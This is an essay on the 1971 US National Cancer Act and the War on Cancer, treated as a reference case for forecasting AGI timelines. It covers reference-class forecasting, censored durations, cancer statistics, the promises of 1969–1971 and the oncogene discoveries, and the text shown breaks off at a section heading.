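# The War on Cancer of 1971 as a guide to how long AGI might take

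## Cancer, the 1971 Act and forecasting from past projects

The War on Cancer is the common name for the effort that the United States government began with the National Cancer Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on 23 December 1971. A forecaster who wants to know how long a new scientific project will take might well look back at it, but would struggle to give it a duration. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing are easier. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, President Roosevelt approved production of the bomb on 19 January 1942 and scientists from Los Alamos tested one on 16 July 1945, three and a half years later. The Moon landing took eight years and two months, from 25 May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal (NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview*), to 21 July 1969 in universal time, when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface (The Planetary Society's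 *Apollo 11*). Doctors now usually cure some cancers but can do little about others, and there has been no day on which anyone could announce that the job was done.

By 1970, cancer had become the second leading cause of death in the United States, according to *National Cancer Act of 1971* by the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research. *The National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971) authorised $400 million for fiscal year 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974, plus $90 million over the three years for joint work with state health agencies. It required the NCI's director to plan an expanded and coordinated research programme, and it provided for fifteen new clinical research centres. It also created a three-member President's Cancer Panel, whose duties included telling the President immediately about any delay.

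The War on Cancer looks comparable to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though other definitions exist. Both have a grand stated goal, a serious research field and a great deal of money, which in the case of cancer is public. Enthusiasts for both have predicted early dates for success, and some backers of the cancer effort promised victory by 1976. In the year of the Act, Nixon's *State of the Union Address* (1971) compared the cancer effort to two completed projects, splitting the atom and landing on the Moon.

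### Reference classes and base rates

The method behind the forecaster's list owes much to a textbook project that ran years late. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down privately how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that roughly 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it was as optimistic as the others. The team took eight more years to finish the textbook, which nobody ever used.

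Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's first approach, extrapolating from the chapters written so far, the "inside view". The "outside view" starts from other people's projects. Those projects form the **reference class**, a set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to inform a forecast about it. The **base rate** is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that class. Among Fox's teams, 40 per cent failed and the rest took seven to ten years. The forecaster uses the base rate as a starting estimate, as if knowing only the new project's class, and then adjusts for particulars. Fox ranked Kahneman's team a little below average, so the adjusted forecast was slightly worse than the base rate. Kahneman calls the closeness of the eight-year result a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. He claims that a well-chosen class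 will make the forecast roughly right.

Planners of roads and railways have since turned this into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives three steps: find a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, then place the new project in that distribution. The first step is the hardest, because the class has to be "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable". *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) stresses that it must also include the failures. If Fox had thought only of finished textbooks, he would have got the seven to ten years right but missed the 40 per cent that failed. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) makes explicit the method's assumption that the new project will do no better and no worse than the old ones. Planners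 may depart from this assumption only on strong evidence, because each adjustment could reintroduce the original optimism.

Roads are easier to forecast from past projects than AGI is, because governments have built thousands of roads and there have not been thousands of attempts at anything like AGI. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used several broad classes of project instead of one narrow one. He gave most weight to "highly ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is trying to develop", and his central estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Conquering cancer seems to belong in a class like that, but it has not yet been done, so it can't provide a completion time.

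### What a duration entry needs

A **duration entry** is a line in the forecaster's list that gives a project and the time it took. To fill it in, the forecaster needs a start date, a test of completion and the date the project passed the test.

The choice of start date can double a project's measured length, even for the bomb. The three and a half years above run from Roosevelt's approval. Counting from Albert Einstein's letter to Roosevelt of 2 August 1939 gives almost six years, and counting from 13 August 1942, when the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build the weapon, gives just under three. The gap is larger for the War on Cancer, because Congress had already founded the National Cancer Institute in 1937, according to the institute's *The United States' National Cancer Policy Legislative History*. A forecaster writing in 2026 could count 55 years from the 1971 Act or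 89 from the institute's founding. For AGI, Davidson counts from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI began as a field.

Still, a forecaster who is unsure when a project started can try several dates and see how much the forecast changes. It is harder to manage without a **completion criterion**, the test that decides whether and when a goal counts as reached. Apollo 11 had an unusually good one. NASA's *50 Years Ago* reproduces the official objective from June 1969: "Perform a manned lunar landing and return." The return came a few days after Armstrong's first step, but that difference is too small to matter to a forecast.

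In the 1971 Act, Congress asked for a yearly report on progress towards the programme's objectives but set neither a target date nor a result that would count as success. The Act's stated purpose is "to advance the national effort against cancer". One of its findings is that new scientific leads, if researchers exploited them fully, might bring forward the time when "more adequate preventive and therapeutic capabilities are available", but it does not specify how adequate they would need to be. A House bill of October 1971 had a bolder aim in its title, to strengthen the institutes "in order to conquer cancer" (Cancer History Project, 1971). In the title that Congress enacted, the aim is "more effectively to carry out the national effort against cancer", which has no defined endpoint.

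The gap matters because people can fill it in different ways that all sound reasonable. The National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *The 1971 National Cancer Act*, written as the twenty-first century approached, judged that the legislators' original vision had been "largely realized". It described that vision as creating a broad national programme to speed up research and bring the results to patients. A forecaster who uses that criterion can record a duration of under thirty years, but one who takes the goal to be a cure for every cancer has no duration to record.

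A missing completion date can still inform a forecast if the forecaster knows why it is missing. A **censored case** is a project that is unfinished when the data end, so only its minimum duration is known. The term comes from survival statistics, where researchers may lose touch with a patient who was alive at the last contact. Leaving these cases out biases the estimate toward short durations, because slow projects are the most likely to be unfinished. In an invented set of five projects, for example, three finished after 4, 8 and 20 years, and two were still running when their records stopped at 10 and 55 years. A forecaster who drops the two unfinished projects gets a median of 8 years.

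The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, keeps each unfinished project in the count for as long as the records follow it:

- Just before year 4 all five projects were running, and one finished, which leaves 80 per cent unfinished.
- Just before year 8 four were running, and one finished. Three-quarters of 80 per cent is 60 per cent.
- At year 10 the fourth project leaves the count, without counting as a success.
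- Just before year 20 two were running, and one finished, which halves 60 per cent to 30.

The unfinished share first drops below half at year 20, so the estimated median is 20 years instead of 8. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applies this estimator to well-known mathematical conjectures, many of them still open. It finds a half-life of about 100 years but warns that various biases probably distort the figure. The method suits mathematics because a conjecture has a date of proposal and, once proved or refuted, a date of resolution.

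Two other kinds of blank can be mistaken for censored projects. The teams in Fox's 40 per cent had stopped, so the right entry for them is "failed". And if a project's criterion is unclear, a forecaster cannot call the project censored, because that requires knowing that it has not yet met the criterion.

### What cancers share and where they differ

Part of the trouble is the word "cancer". According to the National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?*, all cancers involve cells that multiply out of control and spread from where they began. A normal cell divides when signalled to, stops when it meets its neighbours, and dies when it is old or damaged. Cancer cells grow without the signal, don't respond to signals that should stop or kill them, and invade nearby tissue. Many also escape the immune system, which would normally remove them. A benign tumour is also a mass of surplus cells, but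 it doesn't invade nearby tissue and usually doesn't grow back after it is removed. Cancer cells can break off and travel through the blood or lymph system to start new tumours elsewhere. This process, called metastasis, causes most cancer deaths.

Cancer is caused by changes to genes, which can be inherited or come from copying errors when cells divide or from damage by things like tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light. Three kinds of gene matter most. Proto-oncogenes promote normal growth, and an altered one can keep a cell growing nonstop. Tumour suppressor genes restrain growth unless a mutation disables them. DNA repair genes fix damage, so a cell that loses one accumulates mutations faster. The changes usually build up slowly over a lifetime, which is one reason cancer mostly affects older people.

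Cancers have that much in common, which made the idea of a single enemy plausible. But there are more than 100 types, and they differ in ways that affect how they might be cured. Carcinomas, the most common, start in the epithelial cells that cover the body's surfaces and line its organs, while sarcomas start in bone and soft tissue. Leukaemias start in the bone marrow and form no solid tumour, so surgery can't remove them. The organ of origin still matters after a cancer has spread. The National Cancer Institute's training module *What Is Cancer?* explains that breast cancer that reaches the lung still behaves like breast cancer.

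Even cancers that began in the same organ may be different diseases. Each person's cancer has its own combination of genetic changes, cells within one tumour can differ from each other, and new changes appear as the tumour grows. Some of these changes determine whether a given drug will work, so a treatment that cures one cancer may do nothing for another, even one that looks the same. A few treatments suit any patient whose cancer has the mutation they target, wherever it began.

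### Incidence, mortality and survival

The effort has no agreed finish line, so people track its progress with three main measures. **Incidence** is the number of new cases in a population in a year, usually per 100,000 people. **Mortality** is the number of deaths, again per 100,000 people a year. **Survival** is the share of patients still alive some time after diagnosis. *Cancer Survival* (Mariotto, Noone and colleagues, 2014) points out that mortality is measured over the whole population and survival only over people with a cancer diagnosis, so one is not simply the reverse of the other.

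Raw mortality misleads over long periods because populations age, and cancer is much more common at older ages. For example, the National Cancer Institute's registry counts of breast cancer in Black American women for 2018–2022 show 87 cases at ages 20–24 and 9,716 at ages 60–64. The two age groups differ in size, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold difference. A country whose people live longer will therefore have more cancer deaths even if the risk at every age stays the same. **Age-adjusted mortality** removes this effect by averaging the death rates of all age groups with fixed weights, which come from the age mix of a standard population. The National Cancer Institute uses the United States population in 2000.

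| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people under 65 | 90% | 80% |
| Share of people 65 and over | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths per 100,000 under 65 | 50 | 45 |
| Deaths per 100,000 at 65 and over | 1,000 | 900 |
| Crude mortality per 100,000 | 145 | 216 |
| Mortality adjusted to Year 1's ages | 145 | 130.5 |

Cancer became 10 per cent less deadly at every age, but the crude rate rose by almost half, to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 900 = 216, because the share of old people doubled. With Year 1's age mix, the rate would have been 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 900 = 130.5, which is 10 per cent below Year 1's rate.

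**Five-year relative survival** adjusts for the fact that cancer patients also die of other causes. It is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, divided by the share expected among similar people without the disease. If 72 per cent of patients are alive and the expected figure is 90 per cent, relative survival is 80 per cent. This means, as the Canadian Cancer Society explains under *relative survival*, that the patients are 80 per cent as likely to live five more years as people of the same age and sex in the general population. According to the CDC's *Relative Cancer Survival*, cancer deaths are a small enough part of all deaths that the general population can stand in for people without cancer.

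It holds less well for some groups. People who go for screening tend to be healthier than average, so for cancers that doctors find mainly by screening the figure can exceed 100 per cent. Earlier diagnosis is a bigger problem. A man who dies of his cancer at 70 counts as a death within five years if doctors found it at 67, but as a five-year survivor if they found it at 63, even though he dies on the same day in both cases. Mariotto and colleagues therefore prefer mortality for comparisons across time, though they grant that mortality alone cannot separate better treatment from earlier detection or from prevention.

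Relative survival gives statisticians a test of completion that they can apply to one type of cancer at a time, at least where the comparison group is a fair match for the patients. The researchers who first took it up were interested in cure. They wanted to know whether patients' survival returned to the level of the general population and, if so, how long after diagnosis. From that point, the cancer would no longer be causing extra deaths.

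## What was promised between 1969 and 1971

The campaigners for the 1971 Act used the word "cure" much more boldly than the statisticians did. On 9 December 1969, a lobbying group called the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran an advertisement in the Washington Post, *Mr. Nixon*, telling the President that he could cure cancer. The group's founder, Mary Lasker, was a philanthropist who had campaigned for medical research since the 1940s. According to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*, she felt by the late 1960s that things were moving too slowly, and she paid for full-page advertisements in the Post and the New York Times.

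### A cure by the bicentennial

The Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer wrote that doctors could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer with drugs, and that 37 other drugs could bring temporary remission in 17 more. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought the country lacked only the will, and the kind of money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. The committee asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" By then, in 1976, it suggested, cancer could be "almost nonexistent", as smallpox, diphtheria and polio already were.

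The 200th birthday fell on 4 July 1976, so the committee was proposing to deal with the other 196 or so types in about six and a half years. It stopped short of promising this, since the date appears in a question and not in Farber's words. But "almost nonexistent" was the clearest criterion for completion that anyone offered in these years. It was also very demanding. Even a drug that cured every patient would not have met it, because people would still have been getting cancer.

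A memo in Lasker's papers, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, makes a similar case more carefully. It is unsigned and undated, but it refers to the Moon landing as past, so it can't be earlier than July 1969. It proposes that Nixon appoint a commission to make the conquest of cancer a national goal for 1976, and notes that the United States had succeeded with the atom and in space once it set such a goal and paid for it. The memo also contains two admissions that are missing from the advertisement. It says that the cancers drugs could treat successfully were "minor forms", while the biggest killers went only into temporary remission. It also notes in a parenthesis that "Cancer is really a group of diseases", but draws no conclusion from this about the 1976 date.

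Congress adopted the bicentennial deadline in 1970. *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a background paper for members of Congress, summarises the relevant bills and resolutions. Representative Rooney, a New York Democrat, introduced House Concurrent Resolution 675 on 8 July 1970. The House passed it a week later, the Senate passed an amended version on 28 August, and the House accepted the amendment on 30 September. According to McKenzie, the vote was unanimous, and the resolution expressed the sense of Congress that the conquest of cancer should be "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976".

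That resolution is the nearest thing to an official promise with a date, but it was not binding, because a "sense of Congress" resolution only records an opinion and provides no money. McKenzie's summary also gives no definition of conquest. Some members preferred a later deadline. Representative Gallagher of New Jersey and his co-sponsors introduced a series of resolutions, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1087* (1970), for a national commitment to cure and control cancer "within this decade". They wanted at least $650 million a year for it, nearly three times the National Cancer Institute's funding at the time, but their resolutions were still in committee when that Congress ended. Rooney introduced a new resolution in January 1971, and McKenzie's summary of it does not mention the 1976 deadline.

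### The Senate's panel of consultants

Lasker had also been looking for someone to appoint the commission. In an oral history interview, she recalled a letter of 30 December 1969 with the news that Nixon was interested. By then she half hoped he would do nothing, because Senator Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat, was interested too. Yarborough succeeded in April 1970, when the Senate authorised a study with help from outside consultants. According to the Cancer History Project's *Report of the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer*, the study was to cover research into the "treatment, cure and elimination" of cancer, the research's prospects of success, and ways to succeed "at the earliest possible time".

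The panel had 26 members. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the Act, writes that Lasker dominated their selection. The chairman was Benno Schmidt, an investment banker who sat on the board of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York. Rettig calls his selection "a stroke of political artistry". The panel presented its report on 4 December 1970, at a hastily called hearing that few reporters covered. Yarborough, who had already lost his seat, complained at the hearing that the government spent 89 cents per person a year on cancer research and $410 on defence.

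According to Rettig, the panel acknowledged that scientists did not fully understand the nature of cancer, but argued that the advances of the previous decade had opened up far more promising lines of research than ever before. It recommended a new National Cancer Authority, independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal group of medical research institutes that includes the National Cancer Institute. According to McKenzie, the panel modelled this agency on NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, and wanted its budget to rise from $400 million in fiscal year 1972 to $1 billion in 1976.

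The panel's budget peaked in 1976, the bicentennial year, but the panel did not make that year a deadline. It defined the agency's mission as the conquest of cancer "at the earliest possible date", which set no particular date. Its prediction was also milder than the panel's name suggests. It believed an intensified assault would produce "extraordinary rewards", which a programme could do without completely curing any cancer.

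Schmidt later said that the panel had never expected to skip the basic science. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* quotes his recollection from 1995: "We clearly needed fundamental basic research", he said, before anyone could hope to cure such diseases. Scientists who did not know the panel's members had suspected them of taking money from other fields and spending it on applied research before the fundamental knowledge existed. Schmidt was speaking 24 years after the Act, when it was clear that no quick cure had come, and he may have remembered the panel's views too favorably. The report's admission about the nature of cancer partly supports him. Still, the panel had asked for an agency like NASA, which scientists understandably took for a plan to apply knowledge that nobody yet had.

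### What Nixon said

In his State of the Union address of 22 January 1971, Nixon asked for another $100 million for what he called "an intensive campaign to find a cure" for cancer, and said he would request more if researchers could use it effectively. He gave no date in the passage, which the National Cancer Institute reproduces. Robin Wolfe Scheffler, a historian of science whom KFF Health News interviewed, thinks Nixon's motive was largely electoral. Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in 1972, was sponsoring the bill to create the new agency that the panel had proposed, and Nixon wanted to take the issue away from him.

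By May Nixon had a plan of his own, which he called a "cancer cure program". He wanted to keep it inside the NIH but have its director answer to the President, supported by a management group whose one goal would be to cure cancer. When he announced the plan in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, Nixon (1971) also passed on a warning from the experts he had consulted that biomedical research was notoriously unpredictable. He said the country should prepare for "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration".

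He made the same reservation when he signed the Act on 23 December. The Cancer History Project's *Speeches, footage, and dispatches from Dec. 23, 1971* reproduces both his written statement and his spoken remarks. In the statement, he said of biomedical research that "its rate of progress cannot be predicted with confidence". In his remarks, he described the national commitment as one for "the conquest of cancer, to attempt to find a cure", and added that he did not want to raise false hopes by signing a law. He was much less guarded about resources, saying that Congress was now totally committed to providing whatever funds were necessary. He firmly promised effort without promising when it would succeed.

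KFF Health News reports a widespread belief that a cure for cancer would arrive within five years, in time for the 1976 bicentennial. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021) attributes the promise to the "most optimistic" of the Act's boosters, which fits the documents better. The 1976 date came from Lasker's circle and a symbolic resolution, not from the President or the panel, and most scientists in the field did not support the plan.

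### The case against a Moon shot for cancer

Rettig writes that the NIH and most of the biomedical scientific community opposed the legislation. McKenzie set out their case in February 1971, ten months before the Act became law. The main argument was that engineers already had the technological capability to reach the Moon when Kennedy set that goal in 1961, and had to apply it, whereas nobody could be sure that the capability to cure cancer existed. Promising leads did not guarantee success, because the outcome of biomedical research is hard to predict.

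The sceptics also pointed out that cancer is many diseases, so a cure for one type might not work on any other. A Moon programme has to solve the problem of landing only once, but a cancer programme that cured one type might have to start almost from the beginning on the next.

Scientists also worried that a crash programme would damage the research it depended on. Many great discoveries come from accidents or unplanned ideas, and they feared that an agency working through contracts towards fixed ends would leave little room for these. More money than good researchers could use would pay for second-rate projects, and first-rate researchers would then have to clear up the confusion caused by bad data. Every dollar and scientist that went to cancer would also be unavailable for other chronic diseases, such as cardiovascular disease, which killed about a million Americans in 1969, roughly three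 times as many as cancer.

Supporters of the new agency replied that the Institute could not absorb spending on the scale they had in mind, and that a simpler chain of command would spread results faster. They considered the conquest of cancer a realistic goal, held back only by a lack of money and planning. McKenzie agreed that money had been at least one major obstacle. As evidence that the science was ready, supporters could point to recent progress with drugs for leukaemia and with viruses that cause cancer in animals, although nobody had yet isolated a cancer-causing virus from a human.

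These replies deal with organisation better than with knowledge. More money speeds up a project if its workers know what to do but cannot afford to do it, and in 1971 nobody had shown that this was true of most cancers. But in McKenzie's account, whether a crash programme could eradicate cancer was an open question. The sceptics did not claim to know that the programme would fail or that success would take fifty years, so their uncertainty was a reason to set no date, early or late.

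Craig Thompson, then the head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, made nearly the same argument half a century later. He told the center that NASA had the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, but that researchers still do not understand all of the basic science of cancer. He also credited the Act with paying for tools that later discoveries needed. So the sceptics could have been right about the deadline even if the money was well spent.

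### What the Act changed

The scientists won much of the argument over organisation. In January 1971, Senators Kennedy and Javits introduced a bill for a wholly separate National Cancer Authority. In July the Senate voted 79 to 1 for a compromise, which the National Cancer Institute's *Conquest of Cancer Act* (2021) describes as an independent Conquest of Cancer Agency within the NIH. A House subcommittee then held eleven days of hearings, and in November the House passed a different bill by 350 to 5. The final Act kept the existing Institute inside the NIH and gave the Institute's director unusual powers, without creating the Authority or the Agency.

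The most unusual provision of the Act, as the U.S. Congress passed it, concerns the budget. The director of the National Cancer Institute sends a yearly budget estimate for the cancer programme straight to the President. The director of the NIH and the cabinet secretary above him may comment on the estimate but may not change it, and the money Congress appropriates goes directly to the Institute. The President appoints the Institute's director, who reports to the director of the NIH on everything except the budget.

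Smaller provisions helped the director move quickly. He could approve grants of up to $35,000 after scientific review, without waiting for his advisory board's recommendation, and could bring in up to fifty outside experts. The fifteen new clinical centres, like existing ones, could each receive up to $5 million a year, not counting construction, for renewable three-year terms.

The Act authorised a total of $1.59 billion over three years, but this was only a limit on what Congress could later provide. According to Nixon, the programme's actual operating level when he signed the Act was $337.5 million, well below the $400 million authorised for research alone that year. This was still almost 50% more than the Institute's regular appropriation for 1971.

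The Act does not contain the words "cure" or "conquest". Each year the director must prepare a progress report and a new plan for the next five years, so the plan's end date moves forward every year. The President's Cancer Panel must evaluate the programme's "efficacy" annually, but the Act does not specify a measure. Some of the formal findings seem to come from the sceptics' side of the debate. Congress declared that the current understanding of cancer was the result of "broad advances across the full scope of the biomedical sciences", and that an effective attack on cancer needed all the resources of the NIH.

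### The goals on offer

Even the word "cure" had several meanings. In March 1969, in *Remarks on Accepting the "Sword of Hope" of the American Cancer Society*, Nixon (1969) said he had been surprised to learn that one and a half million people "have been cured". The American Cancer Society, whose figures McKenzie reproduces, counted patients as saved if they were alive five years after treatment. By that measure, the share saved had risen from under one in five in 1937 to one in three by 1971. The society thought it could reach one in two if doctors made earlier and better use of existing methods, so this kind of progress required no scientific breakthrough. The advertisement's claim that drugs could cure four types of cancer referred to treatments that work against a whole type. Its hope for 1976 involved a third meaning, that hardly anyone would have cancer at all.

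| Goal | Who set it | Date for success | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer | Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, December 1969 | 1976 | Cancer almost nonexistent, like smallpox or polio |
| Conquest of cancer as a national crusade | Congress, in Rooney's resolution, September 1970 | 1976 | None in McKenzie's summary |
| Cure and control cancer | Gallagher's resolutions, 1970 and 1971 | "Within this decade" | None in McKenzie's summaries |
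| Conquest of cancer | Schmidt's panel, November 1970 | The earliest possible date | None in McKenzie's account |
| Find a cure | Nixon, January 1971 | None | A cure, which he did not define |
| Advance the national effort against cancer | The Act, December 1971 | None | None |

Only the advertisement included both a date and a test of success. A forecaster who adopts that test can classify the War on Cancer as a censored case, meaning that the goal has not yet been reached. KFF Health News noted on the Act's fiftieth anniversary that about 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year, so the disease is plainly not "almost nonexistent." But the test comes from a lobbying group's advertisement, and Congress left it out of the law.

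The starting point is also uncertain. Rettig regards the Act as a reformulation of existing policy, since cancer had been on the government's formal agenda since Congress founded the Institute in 1937. Members of Congress talked about an attack on cancer long before Nixon did. In the preamble to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. J. Res. 576* (1961), Representative Fogarty wrote that the Institute and the American Cancer Society had already waged one for twenty-five years, and called it the most massive ever mounted against a single disease. The start could be placed as early as 1922, when the Public Health Service began cancer research, but in 1928 Senator Matthew Neely complained that the government had never appropriated a dollar specifically to combat cancer.

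Someone who wants to time the whole organised effort could reasonably start from 1937, though the Institute received only $400,000 in 1938, compared with about $230 million in 1971. Someone interested in what a large, well-funded push can do would start from 1971, or perhaps from the mid-1950s, when the Institute's appropriations first rose sharply. The choice also changes how wrong the 1976 date looks. The campaigners expected success about five years after the Act, and 55 years have passed without it, eleven times as long. Measured from 1937, they expected success after 39 years, and the effort is now in its ninetieth year, a little over twice as long.

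## The first curable cancers and the search for a common cause, 1972–1985

The 1976 deadline would have been less far-fetched if cancer had a single cause, because one vaccine or drug might then have worked against most types. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a set of anniversary statements by people who had shaped or run the programme, Nixon said "we now know" that cancer is a "Hydra-headed monster" with no single cure. But when he signed the Act, scientists still disagreed about whether cancer was one problem or many, and the National Cancer Institute was spending heavily on an idea that, if correct, would have made it one problem.

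### The search for a human cancer virus

The idea was that viruses cause cancer. Around 1910 Peyton Rous, a pathologist in New York, ground up a hen's tumour, filtered out everything as large as a bacterium, and used what remained to give other chickens cancer. Few people followed this up until 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that a virus could cause leukaemia in mice, according to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute’s Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Soon afterwards, Sarah Stewart and Bernice Eddy isolated a mouse virus that produced 23 different types of tumour in hamsters, which showed that a single agent could cause what looked like many diseases, at least in hamsters.

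The polio vaccine was the model for the next step. An aggressive, well-funded campaign had produced it much sooner than most experts predicted, leaving skilled virologists looking for a new problem. In 1964 the Institute set up a Special Virus Leukemia Program, later expanded to all cancers. IrishHealthPro's *Cancer research* puts the cost of the virus work over 15 years at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars. The managers used planning methods from NASA and the defence department, and prepared to mass-produce a vaccine before anyone had found a human cancer virus. Baker, who led the programme, argued that too many people were dying for the Institute to wait until scientists agreed.

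The historian Robin Scheffler searched medical journals and congressional testimony for the discovery that had justified the programme, and couldn't find one. He told the Cancer History Project that it was "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Many doctors doubted the idea because their patients did not seem to catch cancer from each other.

*Oncogenes of RNA Tumor Viruses as Determinants of Cancer* (Huebner and Todaro, 1969) offered a way around that objection by proposing that animals inherit the viral genes instead of catching them. On this theory, viruses had infected the germ cells of distant ancestors, whose descendants inherited the viral genes in their chromosomes. Huebner and Todaro called these genes the virogene, and the part that could make a cell cancerous the **oncogene**. They thought the oncogene normally did nothing, but that chemicals,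 radiation or another virus could switch it on.

If this theory was right, every cause of cancer worked through the same kind of gene. Huebner (1981), in *This week's Citation Classic*, said that it covered "all carcinogenesis", including cancers due to ageing. He also reported that vaccines based on the oncogenes' products had prevented virtually all types of cancer in mice and rats, and he hoped for something similar in people. Anyone who accepted the theory in 1971 had a reasonable basis for expecting the War on Cancer to be short.

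It is hard to say how many scientists believed that viruses caused all cancers. The Nobel Assembly (1989) later called this "the favourite theory" of the mid-1960s. But Temin (1972), one of the leading researchers in the field, wrote in *The RNA Tumor Viruses* that the relationship of these viruses to human disease was unknown. In 1974, a committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder found that most scientists thought viruses were a probable cause of "some human cancers". That would have justified looking for viruses, but it did not imply that all cancers had a common cause.

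Zinder's committee thought the Institute was conducting the search badly. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, the programme had spent $42 million, about a tenth of the Institute's budget, through 131 contracts in a year. Some contract reviewers held generous contracts themselves. The committee said the programme's targets had "become fuzzy" since 1964 while its funds kept growing, so that it seemed to exist for its own sake. The committee still wanted the work to continue, with open competition for the money.

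### The 1976 discovery

J. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, at the University of California, San Francisco, tested Huebner and Todaro's theory with Rous's chicken virus. Varmus explains how in his Nobel lecture, *Retroviruses and Oncogenes I* (1989). Other researchers had already shown that the virus needed one gene, later named *src*, to cause cancer but not to reproduce. Peter Vogt had isolated mutants that multiplied normally but caused no cancer. Their genetic material was about 15 per cent shorter, and the missing piece seemed to be *src*.

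The group wanted a probe, a strand of DNA that would pair with *src* and with nothing else. Gene cloning did not exist yet, so they made the probe by subtraction:

- They copied the complete virus's genes, which are made of RNA, into short radioactive strands of DNA.
- They mixed these strands with RNA from the mutant virus. Any strand that matched a gene the mutant still had paired with it, and the researchers removed the pairs.
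- The strands left over matched only the missing piece.
- They mixed the leftover strands with DNA from healthy birds and measured how much of the probe paired.

The probe paired with chicken DNA, as Huebner and Todaro would have predicted. But it also paired extensively with DNA from quail, ducks and emus, which are very distant relatives of chickens. A second probe, for the rest of the virus's genes, paired well with chicken DNA and poorly with DNA from the other birds. If all these genes had come from the same ancient infection, both probes should have paired with DNA from the same birds. *Src* had been in birds for at least 100 million years, apparently without the rest of the virus.

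In 1976 the group concluded that *src* was a normal bird gene. A virus had at some point picked up a copy while multiplying inside a cell, and the copy had changed slightly. Birds had kept the original for so long that it presumably did something useful, probably to do with growth. Critics questioned whether the probe was detecting a working gene. Researchers later answered them by finding an almost identical protein in normal cells and showing that *src* was on a different chromosome from the inherited viral genes. A colleague, Deborah Spector, also found matching DNA in other vertebrates, including humans.

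Bishop and Varmus won the 1989 Nobel Prize for this work. Dominique Stehelin, who made the successful version of the probe, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that he had done everything himself.

Huebner and Todaro were right that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer, but these are the cell's own genes, which viruses acquired from cells. Huebner's 1981 account blurs the difference by calling the oncogene a "host cell gene", whereas the 1969 paper had called it part of the viral information.

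### Why one kind of cause did not mean one cure

The discovery revived the hope of finding a common cause, in a new form. Bishop (1989), in *Retroviruses and Oncogenes II*, recalled thinking that such genes might be "a final common pathway" to cancer, whether the trigger was a chemical, radiation or a virus. In a sense they are, since changes to genes underlie all cancers. But a treatment has to act on a particular gene or protein, and many different ones turned out to be involved.

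By 1989 researchers had identified more than 40 oncogenes. According to the Nobel Assembly, their proteins act at different points along the chain that carries growth signals from a cell's surface to its nucleus. Some are growth factors outside the cell, some are receptors on its surface, and others switch genes on and off inside the nucleus. A drug that blocks a receptor may do little if the fault lies further along the chain. Most cancers also need several successive genetic changes, so the Assembly saw no reason to expect "one single clue" to how cancer starts.

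A vaccine was also poorly suited to cancers caused by mutated human genes. The polio vaccine works because the virus is foreign and the immune system can learn to attack it, whereas the product of a mutated human gene may differ only slightly from a protein that healthy cells need. Even finding the right gene did not guarantee a drug. Scientists had found mutated *ras* genes in human tumours by the 1980s, and one of them, *KRAS*, drives about 30 per cent of cancers, according to OncLive's *UCSF’s Kevan Shokat Wins Stephenson Prize for Cancer Breakthrough* (2026). But the KRAS protein is so smooth that researchers long found nowhere for a drug to bind.

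Bishop did see some grounds for optimism in the list. The known oncogenes seemed to act through only about three broad kinds of biochemical mechanism, and he thought there might be a limited number of ways to make a cell cancerous. That could make cancer easier to understand, though it would still leave dozens of separate targets.

Viruses do cause some human cancers, as Zinder's committee had expected. Hepatitis B can lead to liver cancer, and certain papillomaviruses contribute to cervical cancer. The programme was looking for a cancer vaccine, and Scheffler describes a 1978 meeting at which Baruch Blumberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine against it. David Baltimore, a virologist who advised the programme, replied, in Scheffler's paraphrase, that preventing every case of liver cancer in sub-Saharan Africa would not fulfil their mandate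 to deal with cancer at home. The hepatitis B vaccine later became one of the most effective measures against any cancer.

### Leukaemia, Hodgkin lymphoma and testicular cancer

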